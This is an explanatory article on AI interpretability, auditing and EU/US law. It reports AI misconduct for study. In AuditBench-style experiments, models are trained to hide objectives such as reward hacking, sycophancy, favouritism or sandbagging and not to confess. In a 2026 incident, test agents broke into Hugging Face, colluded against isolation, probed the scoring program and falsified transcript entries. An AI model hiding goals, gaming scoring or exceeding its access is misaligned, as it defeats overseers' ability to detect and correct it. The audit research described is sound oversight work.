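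Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up a few points, instead of black-box models with added explanations. She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model.

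Rudin disputes the common objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, and it predicts readmission correctly for 80% of them. Chance could easily move that figure by one or two points, so the hospital has little reason to prefer this model to any other that scores 79 or 81%. If a large and varied set of models falls within that range, it probably includes a simple one, but someone still has to search for that model and test it.

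If Jabbour and colleagues' biased model had been a scorecard with the line "aged 80 or over: pneumonia likely", anyone who read it would have seen the bias, whereas the heat map showed only some bones. Equally accurate models can also reach their answers in very different ways. On X-rays from the hospitals in its training data, a network that relies on corner markers might be as accurate as one that relies on the lungs, so the accuracy score gives no reason to prefer the lung-based one.

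Critics reply that the argument works better for tables than for images and text. The columns of a hospital's table already have meanings, such as age or number of previous admissions, and a short rule can combine them. A pixel has no such meaning, so a short rule such as "pixel 4,017 must be brighter than 0.6" would not help a doctor understand the image, and it would stop working if the patient stood slightly to the left. An image model has to learn useful features, which people then have to interpret. Language models have the same problem, and weight-sparse ones, which are easier to read, need far more computation.

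Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where the data are a table with meaningful columns. A developer who proposes a black box for such data should first show that a serious search for a simple model failed. For X-rays and chatbots, a simple model of comparable accuracy may not exist, and people will have to rely on imperfect explanations and on tests of the model's behaviour.

### When trust is warranted

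People's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how much it helps them. Among Bansal and colleagues' participants who judged beer reviews, 57% found the AI useful when it showed only its confidence, compared with 70% when it gave the expert-written explanations that presented both sides in uncertain cases, though accuracy was no better. In the study of forcing people to think, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a survey included in the systematic review of medical imaging, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and understandability, but those ratings don't measure whether the maps would improve a diagnosis.

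A better measure is how often people accept right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, people accept 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 70 cases. The table compares two possible explanations.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
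|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 4 | 88 |

Explanation A makes people accept 90% of the advice whether it is right or wrong. It improves their decisions only because the AI is usually right, and they would do better to accept all the advice and get 80 right. Explanation B helps them recognise the AI's mistakes, so the extra trust it creates is warranted. A study that reported only overall accuracy would show an improvement from both explanations.

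Explanations like A could become more common. Horvitz and West argued in 2026 that models are coming to understand people faster than people understand models. If so, a model may be able to predict which explanation a person will accept, and training it on users' approval could make its explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

Researchers can check for this by giving people wrong explanations as well as wrong advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which clinicians saw a recommended insulin dose with an explanation whose reasons the researchers had secretly shuffled. For example, a blood test might be given the weight that belonged to the patient's diet. If clinicians accept doses with shuffled reasons as readily as doses with the real ones, the content of the explanation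 is not persuading them.

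## Audits of trained models

The clinicians and chess players in these experiments judged one piece of advice at a time, but an auditor has to judge a whole model, including what it might do in situations nobody has tried. How much an audit can establish depends partly on what the developer lets the auditor see.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor who can only query a model (black-box access) can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 inputs drawn at random from real conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate in such conversations is then below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in up to about 300 of them. The result also does not cover inputs unlike those in the sample, such as a secret phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

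*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model can't audit it thoroughly. They have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and they can't separate the model from any filters the developer has placed around it. The model's own explanations may not match how it reached its answers. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

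With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's weights and activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor can find cases of this by querying the model, and can also test whether any readout of the activations distinguishes the two kinds of user. If none does, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander, although a linear readout could miss information stored in another form. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

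The training data can show where a fault came from. Auditors of widely used datasets have found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors also need the data to check whether a developer used copyrighted work. The developer's records, such as code, design documents and internal test results, show what the developer knew about a risk and how it responded. They also help auditors avoid repeating tests the developer has already run.

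*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could agree, since demanding audits may still need more than this minimum.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights, which others could misuse, or reveal methods to competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Even with remote access, some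 combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Contracts and penalties can discourage auditors from passing on what they learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

Auditors can examine a model in a secure room, but it is harder to decide what they may publish afterwards. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

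### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditors by planting a secret flaw in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way its work is scored, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

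This shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits would succeed, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a less successful blind audit, in which auditors could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones.

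### Automated auditors in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version agrees with users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

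They planted each behaviour in some models by training on chats that demonstrated it and in others, following Marks and colleagues, by training on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of methods gave 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, so a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. The auditor tried each set of tools 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 audits per set. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded.

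Sheshadri and colleagues then added one of five internal tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, a model that describes activations in words, and two kinds of steering. The table gives the average change in success rate for each group of 14 models.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
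| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools changed the success rate by less than half a point on average across all four groups. Much of the harm came from steering the models towards honesty, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The other four tools did about three points better than ordinary chat on average.

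The best tools worked without access to the model's internals and had a second AI model write many varied prompts and collect the answers. Success rose to 58.0% when the prompts made the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% when they made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% when they forced it to begin its reply with chosen words. Without the second model's help, these three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often failed to use them well. They also require more control than a chat window provides, so outsiders who have only a public chatbot may not be able to use them.

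Individual cases suggest why internal evidence added so little. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active latents concerned regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

None of the tools for examining a model's internals helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the model was made to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the favouritism. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the model that describes activations all used activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations may have contained little evidence of the favouritism.

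In another case, the auditor had the evidence but did not understand it. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The autoencoder found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

These results suggest that access to a model's internals does not automatically improve an audit. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, whose argument is about what access makes possible. Better tools might use the same access more effectively, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help using their tools.

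### What outsiders can check

No one knows in advance what an audit of a released model should find. Developers can use internal tools to look for problems, as Anthropic has done with natural language autoencoders before releases. Outsiders without access to the model's activations cannot repeat that analysis or check whether the company chose representative passages, so they have to rely on the company's account.

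Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and outside reviewers see some of the evidence behind them. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This access lets reviewers check whether a company's conclusions follow from its records, but not necessarily whether the records are complete.

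METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report relied substantially on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work, and an internal survey about model use. Anthropic published summaries of the results, and METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company. Readers of the public report can assess Anthropic's reasoning, but they have to trust the company and METR about much of the evidence.

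### Investigating an incident from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour mainly from logs and written reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

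They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

The choice of records affected the investigation. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided a broader set of transcripts in which an agent had used the main message board. From these, the investigators learned that a recurring term they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. To estimate how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

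Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but successful tampering might have left no trace.

The records were far too long for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, described the agents' reports as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI provided the computing credits for this analysis free. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of credits, a cost few outside groups could have covered themselves.

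The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. So they could not change one condition and see whether the agents behaved differently, or intervene to test whether the written reasoning was faithful. The messages are good evidence of what the agents did and how they worked together, but weaker evidence of their motives, because models often don't mention what influenced them.

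The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover these questions and could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some editing decisions. METR stood by its findings, but this pressure will exist whenever auditors need a company's permission to return.

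### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessment.

Publication rights quickly became disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

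Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic funds the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun working inside the company. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff could speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic could not veto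 publication, but it could require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

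METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Employee-like access helped METR form its own judgement, which outsiders largely have to trust.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

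| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Access to saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and monitoring records |
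| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more than query access, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and will not examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the arrangement a retreat from the promise.

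Apollo Research can publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the project. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

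### From planted flaws to accidental ones

Planted flaws, like the planted features in toy networks, let researchers test tools against a known answer. Success on them is harder to interpret than failure, because nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident.

Planted flaws could be easier to find than flaws that develop by accident. Researchers usually plant them with a short burst of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually over a long training run might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws could also be harder to find, because researchers can train a model directly to hide them. A model that developed a similar flaw by accident might reveal it in its chain of thought.

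AuditBench shows that an auditor's success depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted in the model. On average across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Neither percentage can be used to estimate the success rate for a released model.

Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. If serious flaws are rare, false alarms could outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and an audit flags 60% of those and 20% of the others. It would flag 30 flawed models and 190 harmless ones, so only about one in seven flagged models would have a serious flaw. It would also miss 20 flawed models.

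Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. AuditBench tests how one model behaves in conversation, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together over several days. An auditor who questioned a single copy of the same model could have missed that behaviour.

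## Laws and court cases on opaque systems

Judges and regulators often have to settle a case before anyone can explain the network involved. They ask who must give reasons for a decision, who must keep records, and who pays when nobody can show what caused an injury. They rarely need to know how each weight contributed to an output, and a company can answer some of their questions without understanding its network.

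### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main European ruling on what companies must explain about such decisions.

The customer, called CK in the judgment, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, purely automated decision about them. The only explanation Dun & Bradstreet had given CK was that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

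An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already done its duty. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the company would have to disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

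The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this was required by EU law. The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand it. But a calculation's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it. For credit scores, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed with different data.

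Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The judges held that a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. They also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

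The duty can apply to a scoring company even when another company makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

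### Whether a deep network's operator could comply

A lender whose network reads a table of data could probably give the kind of explanation the judges suggested by changing entries and running the network again to see whether the decision changed. Suppose the network approves anyone who scores at least 0.50, and an applicant with two missed payments and one year at her address scores 0.42. With one missed payment she would score 0.47, with three years at her address 0.46, and with both changes 0.53. The lender can truthfully tell her that the two changes together would have reversed the refusal. It can find this out without interpreting the network's weights, but would miss it if it tested only one change at a time.

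The explanation would still be incomplete, because other changes might also reverse the refusal. A table with 20 entries, each with five possible values, allows about 95 trillion different applications. The lender could mention the missed payments but omit that a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal. The applicant would then have no reason to suspect discrimination. An authority with access to the network could discover the postcode's effect by changing only that entry.

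Rerunning the network would still be more reliable than giving each entry an importance score, because of the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

A lender would find it much harder to explain a refusal by a language model that had read an applicant's bank statements and a letter. The file has no fixed list of entries to change, and rewording a sentence might alter the answer for reasons unrelated to credit. The model could write out its reasons, but Chen and colleagues found that models often leave out a hint that changed their answer. The stated reasons would therefore be weak evidence of the procedure the model actually applied. The lender could remove particular facts from the file and record the effect on the answer, and a national court would have to decide whether that was enough of an explanation.

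CK needed to know which facts had counted against her and what would have changed the result. This does not require a unique account of the calculation, so a lender can test it even if several algorithms fit its network equally well, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Experiments like those with clinicians would be needed to find out whether such an explanation helps applicants contest a decision.

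### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The GDPR right depends on someone asking for an explanation. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also imposes duties before anyone complains. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

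Providers of these systems must document them, make them log events automatically and tell the organisations that use them how to interpret the output. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. A provider can meet most of these duties with tests and records. For example, its instructions could warn that a diagnostic model is less accurate for patients over 80, even if nobody knows why.

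Records are less useful for judging whether human oversight works. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could reject the biased model's advice, but it made them less accurate.

The act also creates a right to an explanation. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful. The organisation making the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose an employer's system ranks a job applicant 40th out of 200 and the recruiter interviews the top 20. The employer could explain the system's role accurately without knowing how the network calculated the ranking, but explaining the main elements of the decision might require knowing more, such as which qualifications lowered the applicant's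 rank.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would use the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the final decision. The act's explanatory note, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

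| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation also exempts high-risk systems on the market before these duties begin, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. A bank that keeps using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 could avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, and probably the right in Article 86, well after December 2027, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if unchanged.

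The same regulation strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. For the systems it supervises, including AI built into very large online platforms, the office can order a company to provide access and explanations. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, and penalize companies that do not cooperate. The office can use these powers to overcome secrecy, but not to obtain an explanation that the company itself lacks.

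### Training compute as a legal threshold

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. Providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training (European Commission, 2025). A good summary could help a publisher find out whether a developer had trained on its website. It would not show how those pages affected the weights or a particular answer, so a provider can write it from its records.

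Models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the test: a model presumptively belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists what their providers must do:

- evaluate the model and try to make it fail
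- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and misuse.

Training Chinchilla took about 6% of the threshold compute. A model with about 290 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would reach the threshold. Renting the chips for that run would cost around $22 million, by Denain and Wu's method for converting FLOP into dollars.

Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of dangerous abilities or interpret the network. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ and drops below the threshold without becoming less capable. Distillation can have the same effect. The threshold also ignores compute that users spend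 after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer.

Critics also object that the threshold will cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as based on 2023 technology and reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Epoch AI's projections also suggest that many models will pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

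The act provides for both kinds of error. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk. That may be hard to prove, because tests cannot verify that a model lacks an ability.

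The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine than as a measure of danger. Missing a dangerous model could be far worse than making the developer of a harmless one do some extra testing and paperwork, so regulators also need to look at capable models below the threshold.

### Who pays when nobody can find the cause

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. According to a background note published by the Council of the European Union, the EU revised the rules partly because evidence about complex technology is difficult to gather.

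Under the directive, an injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Suppose a man with diabetes and kidney disease has a commercial app, released in 2027, that uses a deep network to recommend insulin doses. It recommends 14 units when his doctor would have advised 5. He takes the dose, his blood sugar falls dangerously low, and he spends three days in hospital.

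He first has to make his claim plausible, perhaps with a screenshot of the recommendation and his doctor's opinion. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, complaints from other users and the app's log of what he entered. It can protect trade secrets during the case and ask for evidence in a form he can understand. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the app was defective.

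Suppose the developer cooperates, and its tests show dangerous overdoses for 4 in 1,000 users with kidney disease and 1 in 1,000 other users. If the two groups are otherwise alike, three quarters of the overdoses among users with kidney disease are extra, beyond the rate for other users. But nobody can tell from the network's weights whether this man's overdose was one of the extra ones.

The claimant can then argue that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. According to DataGuidance, he must give arguments for this but does not have to prove it or explain the AI system's specific characteristics. He must still show that the app was likely defective or that a defect likely caused his injury, and the test results could support both points. If the court accepts these arguments, it must presume the defect, the causal link, or both, where the network's complexity prevents him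 from proving them. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so the court would have to decide whether the test results were convincing.

The developer can still rebut the presumption. Suppose the log shows that the user entered 180 grams of carbohydrate instead of 18, and the network recommends 5 units when the developer reruns it with the correct number. The typing error explains the overdose better than the kidney disease does. The court could still find the app unsafe for accepting such an unusual number without a check, since manufacturers must allow for foreseeable use. It could also reduce the user's compensation if he was partly at fault. Both sides would argue the case from logs and tests, without explaining the network's internal calculation.

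Developers have another defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer might point out that no expert could have found the fault by reading the weights, but the defence would probably fail here because testing the app on patients with kidney disease revealed the fault. The defence would be stronger for a fault triggered by a very rare combination of inputs, which ordinary testing would miss. EU countries can exclude this defence in some circumstances, so the result may depend on where the claimant sues.

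Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could eventually help claimants in this way. But they don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so a patient injured in 2027 would have to rely on other safety rules.

The directive covers personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so CK could not use it to claim for a refused phone contract. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial app can still be liable for the app.

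### Credit notices and audits in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before deep learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Telling someone their score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been sufficient. The explanation the European judges suggested to the Vienna court would give the applicant more information.

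The commentary describes a way to find the principal reasons in a points-based scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |

Payment history is the main reason for the lender's decision here, followed by length of residence. A deep network does not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one entry can depend on the others. To find the reasons, its operator has to use importance scores or rerun the network with changed entries, and the two methods may rank the reasons differently. A lender that cannot find the real reasons may send a notice that meets the formal requirements but misinforms the applicant.

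In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in guidance that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when they use complex algorithms. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the guidance would not remove it.

State lawmakers have also turned to audits, through SB 315 in Illinois and California's 2026 laws on auditors. Auditors can use records to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. They would need much more than records to certify that a model has no hidden objective, and the AuditBench results suggest that current tools could not reliably support that conclusion.

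The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could ignore its provision for independent assessment without breaking the law. The accord's practical effect depends on what access companies grant and what they let assessors publish.

### Which rules require understanding

These rules differ mainly in whether a company must give the reasons behind a particular decision or can comply with tests and records. None of them requires a company to explain every weight in its network.

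| Rule | What the company must provide | Does it need to understand the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | The procedure and principles it actually applied | To some extent, though rerunning the model with changed data may be enough |
| US credit notices | The principal reasons for a refusal | Enough to identify the factors that mattered most |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Sometimes, if the decision closely followed the output |
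| AI Act, high-risk duties | Documents, logs, instructions and human oversight | Mostly not |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of training content and, above the threshold, evaluations | No |
| Product liability | Relevant evidence it already has | No, but understanding could help it defend a claim |
| White House accord | Independent assessment, voluntarily | Not as a legal duty |

Testing and records suit regulators because other people can check them, but they may not reveal how a model behaves in situations nobody has tried. Product liability partly compensates for this by making the developer pay for some injuries that tests failed to prevent, but only after someone has been hurt.

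Lawmakers could instead require the directly readable models that Cynthia Rudin recommends. For credit scores based on a table of data, this would make it easier to write both the explanations required in Europe and the notices required in the United States, but it would probably amount to a ban on chatbots.
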